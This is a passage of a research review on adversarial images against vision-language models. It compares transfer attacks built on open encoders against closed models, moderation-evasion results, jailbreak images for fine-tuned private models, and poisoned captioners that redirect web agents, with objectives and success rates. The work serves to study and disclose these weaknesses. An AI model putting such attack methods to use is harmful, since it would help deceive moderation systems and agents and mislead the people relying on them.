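An experiment on image classifiers supports the first half of that argument. Gupta and colleagues trained ten small networks that were identical except for their random starting values, then optimized perturbations to make them mistake one class of object for another. Perturbations to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks they had not been optimized on, while perturbations to inner layers mostly failed on those networks. The perturbations were allowed to be large, so the altered images would not necessarily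 have looked normal. The pixel perturbations transferred because the networks had learned nearly the same function, even though their weights differed.

Weights also do poorly on Carlini and colleagues' second condition, that queries should reveal nothing about the secret. The secret that matters is the function the weights compute, and every answer a developer sells reveals a little about that function, even if it reveals almost nothing about any single weight.

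Some researchers have built a proper key into the function a system computes. *Sitatapatra* (2019) embeds one in an image network so that adversarial images made for one copy do not transfer to a copy with a different key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) transforms each picture with a secret key before it enters the network. The algorithm is public, and the developer can change the key by retraining. Both methods deliberately make copies with different keys compute different functions, whereas reordering the weights leaves the function unchanged. But according to *Sitatapatra*, an attacker who can observe a system's inputs and outputs can still build images against that system. Retraining a frontier model to change its key would also be expensive.

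### Whether models are becoming more alike

The protection could also fade without any leak. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they handle different kinds of data. Gupta and colleagues speculate that, if this is right, a single attack on representations might eventually work on all models.

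The main evidence comes from experiments that give pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then check whether both models place the same items close together. The overlap grows as the language model becomes more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks score higher on such comparisons partly by chance. Wider representations look more alike on some measures even when unrelated, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match.

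Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling which caption went with which picture, then corrected the scores. After the correction, the correlation between the language model's capability and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and the overlap in nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

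That conclusion is still in dispute. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, find that the agreement extends to the shortest set of links connecting all the items, though it weakens when the lengths of the links must also match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of the links shared between models only join an item to its nearest neighbour. They also show that the correction by shuffling can remove a trend. On the LLaMA-1 language models it turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85, so they regard convergence on the larger scale as an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) adds a reason to distrust high scores. It found that untrained language models scored 0.864 on CKA and trained ones only 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from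 a shared architecture.

Even complete convergence in this sense would not make attacks on representations transfer. Rotating all of a model's vectors leaves the distances between them unchanged, so two models related by a random rotation would get perfect scores for neighbours and for CKA. Yet by the calculation above, an attack on one model's representation would keep only one or two percent of its strength against the other. Gupta and colleagues found that some pairs of independently developed language models had a CKA score as high as 0.99, but the average cosine similarity between their vectors, which a rotation does change, was below 0.05.

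Withholding weights will protect against image attacks only as long as open and closed models respond differently to the images an attacker can build. Comparing the models on ordinary pictures and captions gives only weak evidence of whether they do. That evidence is more relevant to misperception than to jailbreaks, because a misperception attack moves a picture's representation towards different neighbours, and the part of the convergence claim that has held up best is that models agree about neighbours.

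## Images that change what a closed model sees

In Cui and colleagues' tests, jailbreak images built on an open model had almost no effect on GPT-5, but misperception images work on it almost every time. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used open models to alter pictures so that GPT-5 would describe a different picture. They succeeded in every attempt at GPT-5's low reasoning setting and in at least 96% at the two higher settings. OpenAI's newer models resist more often, but the best attacks still succeed on them more than half the time.

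### Why the attacker needs to know less

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered a photograph of a butterfly until GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite all described somebody in bed surrounded by cats. They did not need to know how those models choose their words, because once a model represents the butterfly much as it represents a bedroom scene, its language model describes a bedroom, as the developer trained it to do.

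The attacker therefore only has to find pixel changes that bring the two pictures close together inside the closed model. An attacker can find these changes with an open encoder such as CLIP if both models have learned similar visual categories. This is plausible given the previous section's evidence that capable models agree on which pictures are neighbours. Nie and colleagues also found high CKA scores between CLIP encoders and the encoders of two open VLMs. They acknowledge that such scores alone don't establish that an attack will transfer, and the attacks' success on closed models is better evidence that it can.

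In simplified form, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\cos\big(E_m(T(x+\delta)),\; E_m(x')\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the butterfly picture, $x'$ is the bedroom picture, $E_1$ to $E_M$ are open encoders, and $T$ crops a random part of the altered picture and enlarges it. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice the cosine, so this is the encoder attack from the first section, averaged over several encoders and many crops.

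Researchers first used open surrogates against closed chatbots in 2023, when Dong and colleagues made Google's Bard misdescribe 22% of the pictures they tried. Zhao and colleagues ran the same method against 2026 models, but counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave a particular false description. The method succeeded on 11% of attempts with GPT-6 Astra and 17% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

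### What averaging achieves

An encoder's gradient combines image changes that would affect many models with changes specific to that encoder. Suppose the shared part has length 1 and the encoder-specific part has length 3, at right angles to it. The gradient then has a cosine of only 0.32 with the shared direction. If the attacker averages the gradients of four encoders whose specific parts are unrelated, the encoder-specific part shrinks to 1.5 and the cosine rises to 0.55.

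Averaging over several models can't help an attack transfer if the models share no weakness. This may be why Schaeffer and colleagues could jailbreak eight VLMs with one image but still failed on a ninth. Models do seem to share some weakness to images that cause misperception. Nie and colleagues report an average success rate of 60% on six models using one open encoder and 81% using three.

Attackers also crop the image during optimization so that their changes work whichever part an encoder receives, since they don't know how the closed model resizes or divides it. M-Attack, which Li and colleagues published in 2025, takes a random crop of the altered picture at each step and moves its features towards those of a random crop of the target picture. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o.

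Zhao and colleagues found that successive steps of M-Attack push the pixels in almost unrelated directions. Even where two successive crops overlap, the cosine similarity between their gradients is close to zero. Moving a crop by a few pixels changes which pixels fall into each of the encoder's patches, which changes the gradient throughout the image.

Their improved method, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of $K$ crops before each step. If the errors of the individual crops have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, they bound the variance of the average by

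$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With a correlation of 0.1, for example, ten crops leave at most 19% of the variance and a hundred leave 11%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few crops, and all the crops share the remaining error.

M-Attack's random crops of the target picture can also give the attack the wrong goal, because a crop may show only background. M-Attack-V2 uses nearly the whole target picture and a few pictures of similar things. It also combines encoders that divide images into squares of different sizes. With these changes, the cosine similarity between successive gradients rises to about 0.2.

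### Results on the GPT-6 models and their competitors

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues attacked six closed models using 100 pairs of pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. A language model scored how well each answer matched the target picture from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.3 counted as success. They first used only CLIP encoders as surrogates, then added two other open models, DINOv2 (an encoder trained on pictures without captions) and InternVL3-1B (a small VLM).

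| Closed model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2, CLIP only | M-Attack-V2, CLIP only, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, two more open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 53% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 52% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 61% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 88% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 97% | 99% |

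Few of these successes are likely to be coincidences, because AttackVLM, a 2023 attack that no longer works, scored at most 5% on any of the six models. The figures from 100 pairs are rough. With 1,000 pairs, the success rates on the three GPT models were 7 to 15 points lower. In a separate comparison of perturbation budgets, M-Attack-V2 reached 58% on GPT-6 Luna at a budget of 16, compared with 76% at the same budget in the main test.

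A match can also be loose. Zhao and colleagues scored answers a second way, by checking them against keywords that people had chosen for each target picture. When the attack used only CLIP encoders, GPT-6 Astra's answers matched at least half the keywords in 50% of cases and all of them in 20%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 88% and 48%.

Success depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the picture, known as the perturbation budget. At a budget of 8, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% of attempts with GPT-6 Astra and 51% with GPT-6.1 Sol. At a budget of 4, its success rates fell to 13% and 20%, and none of the other attacks exceeded 8% on either model. Grok 4.7 was much more vulnerable, with a success rate of 57% even at a budget of 4.

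People can sometimes notice the larger changes. Zhao and colleagues showed participants a mix of altered and untouched pictures, and the participants spotted 42% of the altered ones at a budget of 16 and 27% at a budget of 8. Visible noise matters little if the attacker only needs to keep a banned poster legible, but it matters more if the image must also deceive a human inspector.

### Two other attacks and three ways of counting

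O-Attack, the method of Nie and colleagues, uses three CLIP encoders and compares pictures at several of their late layers instead of only the last. It also moves the altered picture's features towards written captions of the target and away from captions of the original. In simplified form, it maximizes

$$\hat\mu - \lambda\,\hat\sigma^2$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average similarity to the target across encoders and crops, $\hat\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two encoders have the same average as 0.5 on both, but the penalty favours the second result. An image that moves every available encoder somewhat is probably more likely to move one the attacker has never seen.

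O-Attack succeeded on an average of 77.1% of attempts across ten models. M-Attack averaged 36.2% with the same three encoders. The paper calls all ten frontier commercial models but describes four of them as open-weight, so the O-Attack average doesn't measure success against closed models alone. Among the best-known closed models, O-Attack succeeded on 77% of attempts against GPT-5.4, 82% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

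The third attack, IAU-FOA, extends an earlier method, FOA-Attack. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that most attacks compare only the single vector an encoder uses to summarize a picture. FOA-Attack also groups the vectors for individual squares of the picture and matches each group in the altered picture with similar groups in the target. IAU-FOA gives less weight to groups that have no good match, and varies brightness and colour balance during the optimization. Without these variations, its average success rate on six closed models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

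In August 2026 Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on five newer closed models, using 1,000 pairs for each. It succeeded in 56% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Luna, 60% against GPT-5.6 Terra, 61% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 76% against Claude Opus 5 and 81% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, an average of 66.7%.

It would be a mistake to rank the three attacks by their headline figures. All three groups allow changes of 16 levels in their main tests, but most other conditions differ:

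| | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest OpenAI model in the main test | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
| Pairs per model | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Judge | GPT-6.1 Sol | not named | GPT-4o |
| Score needed for success | 0.3 | above 0.5 | 0.5 or more |
| Surrogates | four CLIP encoders, with or without two other models | three CLIP encoders | three CLIP encoders and two other models |

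An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the score required to count as a success. On the scale that Nie and colleagues gave their judge, 0.3 to 0.5 means that two descriptions share a general theme, and 0.5 to 0.7 means that they share a subject. AnyAttack, an older method that trains a network to generate the noise, succeeded on 28% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but on 0.5% against the older GPT-5.4 in tests by Jia and colleagues. The required score probably explains part of that difference, though the two groups also used different pictures and judges.

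Similar rules can still give different results. On GPT-5.4, Nie and colleagues measured a 46.5% success rate for M-Attack-V2, while Jia and colleagues measured 38.3%, even though they gave the attack an additional surrogate. On the same model, Nie and colleagues report 77% for O-Attack, and Jia and colleagues report 67% for IAU-FOA. Most of O-Attack's ten-point lead could therefore come from differences in measurement.

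The choice of pictures also affects the results. Jia and colleagues report 85.5% for IAU-FOA with 100 pairs and 75.0% with 1,000 on the six closed models in their main comparison. The two competing attacks they ran on both sets also scored about ten points higher on the smaller set, so that set probably contained easier pictures.

Changing the budget affects the rates even more. When Nie and colleagues reduced it from 16 to 8, O-Attack's average rate across six models fell from 81% to 48%.

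Despite these differences, all three groups found that images built using only open models succeed against recent closed models in more than half of attempts. O-Attack needs only about four minutes per image on one consumer graphics card. An attacker could avoid most of that computation with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that can be added to any picture. Huang and colleagues built such patterns for CLIP models in 2025, but none of the three groups tested any on current closed models.

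### Why some models look more resistant

In Zhao and colleagues' main test, the GPT-6 models resisted M-Attack-V2 far better than Claude, Gemini or Grok did. OpenAI may have made its models more robust, or the attack's surrogate models may be more similar to the other companies' models than to OpenAI's.

An earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that a model can seem nearly immune to attacks built on one pair of open encoders and still be vulnerable to attacks built on another. They tested such attacks on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Attacks built on a pair that divides images into squares 14 pixels wide succeeded on 94% of attempts with GPT-4o but only 6% with Claude. Attacks built on a pair that uses 32-pixel squares succeeded on 79% of attempts with GPT-4o and 70% with Claude.

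Better attacks have also narrowed the gap between vendors. In Nie and colleagues' tests, M-Attack-V2 did 30 points worse on GPT-5.4 than on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while O-Attack did 4 points worse. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 shrank from 35 points with M-Attack-V2 to 14 with IAU-FOA. Much of the apparent robustness of OpenAI's models seems to have been specific to M-Attack-V2.

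Whether newer models are more resistant also varies by vendor. M-Attack's success rate fell from 98% on GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, while M-Attack-V2's rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the older models and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the newer ones, so the exact changes are unreliable. But a difference in how strict the judges were is unlikely to explain such large changes in opposite directions.

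OpenAI may have adopted a different encoder or moved to early fusion. It may also prepare images differently before the model receives them, train on attacked images, or screen uploads for signs of tampering. None of the three papers identifies the cause of the resistance, and outsiders know too little about the closed models to work it out. The cause affects how long the resistance will last. Training on attacked images might also help against new attacks, but an unusual encoder protects a model only until attackers find a similar surrogate.

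An attacker needs some feedback from closed models to find such a surrogate. Zhao and colleagues chose their encoders partly by checking which combinations worked on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. Jia and colleagues tuned IAU-FOA on six closed models. The researchers had to do this work because the models' weights were withheld, but anyone who reads their papers can skip it.

More reasoning doesn't appear to help models resist these attacks. O-Attack's success on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's o3 can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, it marked the altered area as uncertain and inspected it, but still gave an answer close to the target picture.

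### From a wrong description to actual harm

High success rates for misperception don't contradict the failures to transfer jailbreaks. The model that mistakes a butterfly for a bedroom is as likely as before to refuse to help with a crime. Hiding dangerous content from the model doesn't usually help someone who wants assistance with it, either. If the model mistakes a photograph of a weapon for a bicycle, it has no reason to refuse, but it also can't explain how the weapon works. Misperception can contribute to a jailbreak when the content that the attacker makes the model see is itself part of a harmful request, which is roughly how *Jailbreak in pieces* works.

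Evading moderation is the harm with the most direct evidence. Nie and colleagues took pictures of violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking scenes from UnsafeBench, a collection for testing image moderation, and asked two closed models whether each one contained a given type of unsafe content. Across these four categories, GPT-5.5 caught an average of 76.3% of the unaltered pictures and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 65.7%. After O-Attack altered the pictures, GPT-5.5 caught 9.1% and Claude caught 1.0%. To explain their answers, the models described harmless scenes, such as people walking near a wall when the picture showed violence.

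That experiment tested only a model's verdict, and a platform's moderation system may also compare uploads with known banned pictures, act on users' reports or have people check a sample. But if the platform relies on the model to choose which pictures people review, reviewers will rarely see the altered ones. Cleaning up uploads before they reach the model can weaken the attack, as a later section on defences discusses.

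Altered images could also mislead AI agents, which take actions such as buying products or filling in forms. A seller might alter a product photograph so that a shopping agent mistakes a cheap watch for an expensive one. None of the three papers has an agent act on an altered image, but Nie and colleagues tested whether the effect extends beyond descriptions by asking six models specific questions about the original pictures. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% when the models saw the originals to 16.1% when they saw altered versions. An agent that asked such questions would often get wrong answers, though not necessarily the ones the attacker wanted.

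It is less certain that the attacker can control the details. When Nie and colleagues tried to make models mistake a motorboat for sheep in a field, several models described sheep inside a vehicle, and some mentioned the Yamaha name visible on the boat. Others called the picture surreal or digitally manipulated. Such a loose match may be enough to get a picture past moderation, but a fraud that depends on one convincing detail needs more precision.

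Someone might use an altered image as false evidence, such as a photograph of an undamaged car that an insurer's model describes as badly damaged, or a medical scan changed to support a claim. Zhao and colleagues attacked chest X-rays with success rates of 97% on GPT-4o, 83% on Claude 3.7 and 95% on Gemini 2.5. However, they kept the same targets as in their other tests, so the models described unrelated scenes instead of giving a plausible but false diagnosis. A claims department would probably notice if its model described an X-ray as a street or an animal. These experiments don't show whether an attack that makes a model report a small fracture that isn't there would transfer as well.

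## Closed systems that share parts with open models

The attacks on GPT-6 Astra and its competitors used open encoders as stand-ins because outsiders don't know which encoders those models contain. But some closed products contain parts that anyone can download. A hospital group might fine-tune an open VLM on its own records and keep the result private. A moderation service might put a published encoder in front of a private language model. A large developer might publish a small open model beside its closed flagship. Someone attacking such a system may have some of its real weights, or something close to them. How useful those weights are depends on the attacker's goal and on how much the private parts differ from the public ones.

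### Private versions of an open model

An attacker who knows which open model a company fine-tuned can download a complete set of weights close to the company's own. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what such an attacker could do with two Qwen2-VL models. They made private versions by training each model on 3,927 examples meant to improve its judgement about unsafe requests. The attacker had full access to the original models but couldn't see or query the private versions.

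The researchers varied which parts the training changed, then tried 520 harmful requests. On the model with 7 billion weights, the success rates were:

| Parts retrained | Added text, no attack image | Ordinary jailbreak image | Simulated Ensemble Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15% | 85–99% | 100% |
| Language model | 2% | 41–71% | 93% |
| Language model and connector | 2% | 43–65% | 93% |
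| Language model and encoder | 2% | 0% | 89% |
| Everything | 2% | 0% | 87% |

The ordinary images came from projected gradient descent on the original model, and the ranges cover four perturbation budgets, including one with no limit. Wang and colleagues conclude that such images rarely transfer to fine-tuned models, but their results show this only for models whose encoder changed during fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues say that freezing the encoder is common in fine-tuning. A company that does this may leave its private model vulnerable to the simplest kind of jailbreak image.

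The Simulated Ensemble Attack (SEA) looks for an image that keeps working when the encoder changes. At each step it adds random noise $\eta$ to the encoder's weights $\theta_E$ before computing the gradient, so the optimizer never sees exactly the same encoder twice. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[L(\theta_E + \eta,\; x)\right]$$

If the noise is small and has standard deviation $s$, a Taylor expansion shows what the average rewards:

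$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[L(\theta_E+\eta,\, x)\right] \approx L(\theta_E, x) + \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_{E,i}^2}$$

The first-order term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. The remaining sum measures how sharply the loss curves upward when the weights move, so the optimizer produces an image that works slightly less well on the original encoder but still works when the weights change.

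Suppose the encoder has a single weight that fine-tuning moves by $d$. One image has a loss of $0.1 + 20d^2$ and another has $0.3 + 2d^2$. The first has the lower loss on the original model. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the weight makes the average losses 0.9 and 0.38, so SEA selects the second. If fine-tuning then moves the weight by 0.3, the first image's loss rises to 1.9 and the second's to only 0.48.

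Schaeffer and colleagues achieved strong transfer by attacking eight near-copies of the target. SEA gets a similar effect by adding random noise to the weights of one public model to generate near-copies. Real fine-tuning moves weights in particular directions, but random noise imitated it well enough in these tests.

The image isn't the whole attack. SEA also adds a sentence to each request that dictates how the answer must begin. On the fully retrained 7-billion-weight model, the contributions were very unequal:

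| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Added text alone | 1.9% |
| Added text and an image made without weight noise | 1.9% |
| Image made with weight noise, no added text | 17.7% |
| Added text and an image made with weight noise | 86.5% |

An image made without the noise therefore added nothing to the text, and the headline figure of 86.5% belongs to the combination.

That figure also depends on a generous count. Wang and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the answer contained a particular phrase of agreement and no phrase from a list of refusals. The added text contains a request for that same phrase of agreement, and an answer could count as a success even if the rest of it wouldn't help anyone commit a crime.

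A separate experiment used the image without the added text. The researchers gave the same retrained model 1,225 openings chosen to provoke toxic continuations. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, flagged 49.5% of the continuations with the attack and 5.4% without it. Perspective API, another classifier, flagged 58.2% with the attack and 15.1% without it. Most of the flagged text was obscene or generally abusive, and the classifiers rated only 1% to 3% of continuations as severely toxic. The image clearly changes how the model behaves, but these results are weaker evidence that it can make the model give dangerous instructions.

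On the smaller Qwen2-VL model, safety fine-tuning cut the success rate of the added text alone from 90% of requests to between 5% and 9%, but SEA still succeeded on at least 96%. A company that trains on millions of examples would probably change its weights more than training on 3,927 examples did, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they never used more than 205,000.

Those 205,000 examples were general questions and answers about pictures, with no focus on safety, and training only the language model on them made it refuse far fewer harmful requests. Without an attack, the original model did not refuse 0.4% of harmful requests, compared with 45% for the fine-tuned model. An ordinary jailbreak image at a budget of 16 raised the fine-tuned model's rate to 91%. The image's success rate on the study's main measure was only 3.5%, because few answers contained the required phrase. Wang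 and colleagues attribute most of the non-refusals to the loss of safety training. But the fine-tuned model still refused more than half of the requests without the image, so the image must have had a large effect too. Some of the extra answers may have been irrelevant or garbled.

### A public encoder with a private language model

An attacker who has only the encoder can still ruin a model's view of a picture. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, push the encoder's vectors for the altered picture away from those for the original. In simplified form, with $v_j$ for the vector of the $j$-th square of the picture and $N$ squares in all, the attack solves

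$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \cos\big(v_j(x+\delta),\; v_j(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The formula contains no question, target answer or language model, so one altered picture can disrupt captioning, question answering and any other task in every system that uses the encoder. However, the attacker cannot control what the model outputs instead. The attack would be useless for passing off a cheap watch as an expensive one, but it may be enough to stop a moderation model from recognizing a banned poster.

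Mei and colleagues attacked a CLIP encoder and tested the resulting pictures on three open VLMs that contain it: OpenFlamingo-9B and two versions of LLaVA-1.5. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. The average score fell from 104.8 to 9.8 at a budget of 2 and to 5.8 at a budget of 4. At the larger budget, accuracy fell from 33.3% to 8.1% on questions about text in pictures and from 66.2% to 36.3% on general questions about pictures. A model can often guess the answer to a general question from the question itself, so some of the remaining accuracy on those questions may not depend on the picture.

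The connector gives little protection. If it multiplies the encoder's vectors by a matrix $W$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector, then

$$\lVert \Delta h \rVert \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\, \lVert \Delta v \rVert$$

where $\Delta v$ is the change in the encoder's vectors and $\Delta h$ the resulting change in the visual tokens. As long as $\sigma_{\min}$ is above zero, some of the damage always reaches the language model. The guarantee doesn't cover every design. Gemma 3 averages neighbouring vectors, so opposite changes in two neighbours could cancel out. An attacker who knows the encoder but not the connector might waste some effort this way, although there is no reason to expect all the changes to cancel.

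It also helps an attacker to know which of the encoder's outputs the language model uses. Earlier encoder attacks targeted the vector that summarizes the whole picture, but VLMs like LLaVA use the vectors for the individual squares. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, attacking the summary vector at a budget of 4 reduced the caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, while attacking the vectors for the squares reduced it to 7.1.

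The same group improved the method a year later in *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They observed that pushing vectors away from the original in no particular direction tends to damage only a few features of a picture. They sorted the encoder's vectors for 3,000 other pictures into 20 groups and averaged each group. The attack moves the altered picture towards the group average least like the original, and concentrates on the squares that matter most to the encoder's summary. Across five benchmarks and the same three VLMs, it removed an average of 75.1% of the score at a budget of 4, compared with 68.4% for VEAttack. At a budget of 2, the figures were 72.6% and 61.5%.

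At these budgets the alterations are very hard to see. M-Attack, which relies on transfer, had difficulty doing comparable damage to LLaVA even at a budget of 16, though it had the harder task of producing a chosen description. An attacker who has the real encoder therefore needs to change the picture far less, which matters when a person may also look at it.

The main tests in both studies used open VLMs to simulate closed systems. Since the attacks never use the language model, keeping it private should make little difference. A commercial product might still resize or compress uploads in ways that weaken the attacks.

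### How similar the encoder has to be

Mei and colleagues also tried their pictures on VLMs with other encoders. TeCoA and FARE in the table are versions of the same CLIP encoder that researchers trained on attacked pictures to resist such attacks. The numbers are caption scores, so lower ones mean a more effective attack.

| Target VLM and its encoder | No attack | Pictures made on CLIP | Pictures made on FARE |
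|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with TeCoA | 88.3 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | 102.4 | 100.4 | 48.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 132.3 | 124.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 138.5 | 131.2 | 101.4 |

(The budget was 8 for the LLaVA models and 16 for the others. One attacked score is higher than the score without an attack, probably because the researchers used 500 pictures for the attacks and the full collection otherwise.)

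Images optimized against a CLIP encoder severely degraded the model that used the same encoder but barely affected models that used hardened versions of it. Qwen-VL uses a larger CLIP encoder, and its score fell by only 5%. To exploit a product this way, an attacker would need to know which version of CLIP it uses.

Images optimized against FARE, a hardened encoder, worked on every model in the table. Mei and colleagues explain that small, superficial changes don't fool a hardened encoder, so the optimizer has to distort what the vectors represent. They say such distortions carry over to other encoders. Publishing a hardened encoder to help defenders can therefore also give attackers a better surrogate.

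Many developers start from a public encoder and train it further on ordinary data, as Alibaba did for Qwen3-VL. TeCoA and FARE train encoders specifically to resist attacks, so their results are a poor guide to this case. Ordinary training would probably leave an encoder more vulnerable, but this table doesn't show by how much.

### Why the encoder alone is not enough for a jailbreak

Schaeffer and colleagues found that sharing an encoder did not make jailbreak images transfer. VEAttack did damage the output of three VLMs through the one encoder they shared, but its goal was different. Almost any large change to the visual tokens will spoil a description, but getting a model to comply takes a change in a particular direction, which depends on the connector and the language model. An attacker with only the encoder can change the tokens but doesn't know which direction will make the model comply.

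SEA succeeds at jailbreaking because the attacker has close approximations of the target's encoder, its language model and the connection between them. The targets are all derived from one trained model, whereas VLMs that share only an encoder were trained separately to connect it to a language model.

### Open captioners in front of closed agents

An open component can also expose a closed model when it only supplies that model with text. Some web agents first run the pictures on a page through a small open captioning model. A closed model then chooses actions based on a screenshot and the captions. Wu, Shah and colleagues attacked such agents in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024), using VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shop, a forum and a classified ads site.

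The attacker was an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who could change each pixel value in one picture by up to 16 levels. The picture took up less than 5% of the screenshot. The researchers wrote 200 tasks in which the attacker wanted the agent to do something such as report a false price, put the seller's product in the cart or leave a comment.

An attacker with the captioner's weights could optimize the picture until the captioner wrote text the attacker had chosen. The attacker's message appeared in 92% of the captions passed to GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks. An agent built on the older GPT-4V did so in 67% of tasks.

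Wu and colleagues then removed the open captioner. When GPT-4o wrote the captions, the attacker had to optimize the picture on CLIP encoders and rely on transfer. The attacker's message appeared in 38% of the captions, and the attack achieved 19% of its goals. With no captions, it achieved 10%. Attacks therefore succeeded between one and a half and three times as often with the open captioner. That gap may have narrowed since, because the transfer attacks of 2026 are much stronger than the one Wu and colleagues used.

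The captioner made the agent so vulnerable because it turned an attack on pixels into an attack on text. When the seller wrote instructions into the product listing, the GPT-4o agent followed them in 40% of tasks. Altering the photograph worked nearly as well, without adding any text a person could read.

These rates apply to agents that had reached the page with the altered picture, on tasks they could complete without an attack. The models are at least two generations out of date. Wu and colleagues guess that GPT-4o did better than GPT-4V because OpenAI had trained it to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, and later models may have improved further. Such training is less likely to help against a false colour or price, which the agent has no reason to treat as an instruction.

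The effect of adding a second check to the agent depended on which caption the check received. In one design, an evaluator reviews the agent's actions and asks for another attempt if the result looks wrong. The attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator received an unpoisoned caption. It rose to 36% when the evaluator received the same poisoned caption as the rest of the agent, partly because the evaluator sometimes rejected correct actions. With a search procedure that scored several possible actions before choosing one, the attack succeeded 26% of the time with an unpoisoned caption and 38% with the poisoned one.

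The captioner attack almost never worked when GPT-4o captioned every picture separately and overruled the open captioner where they disagreed. This check required many more calls to GPT-4o, since 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures. An attacker who knew about it could go back to optimizing images on CLIP encoders, a method that had already fooled GPT-4o's own captioning 38% of the time.

### Open and closed models from one developer

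Google publishes the Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models, and Meta publishes Muse Glimmer alongside Muse Spark. Google has described Gemma as built from the same research and technology as Gemini. That documents a common origin but doesn't establish that any Gemini model contains Gemma's encoder, because a company can train two encoders with the same method and get different weights. It is reasonable to suspect that Gemini's encoder resembles the public SigLIP network in Gemma 3, but this is an inference. The shared "Muse" name is even weaker evidence that Meta's two models share an encoder.

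Tests on open model families give some idea of how much access to a related model helps an attacker. Wang and colleagues report that their images, built to keep working after Qwen2-VL is fine-tuned, transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation from the same developer. Rando and colleagues' images for the smaller Chameleon model had no effect on the larger one. On this evidence, publishing a small relative of a flagship model adds little risk of jailbreak images.

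For misperception images, the encoder of a related open model could well be a better surrogate than CLIP, particularly if the flagship's encoder started from the same weights. A fairly simple experiment would test whether building the images on Gemma's encoder instead of CLIP raises their success rate more on Gemini than on Claude or GPT. A clearly larger gain on Gemini would suggest that its encoder is closely related to Gemma's, though not necessarily that their weights are identical.

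Mistral sells access to models and also publishes weights. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that customers already use through its API, secrecy can protect that product only until the day of release. From then on, everyone has white-box access to it, for both kinds of attack.

### Whether outsiders can identify a hidden component

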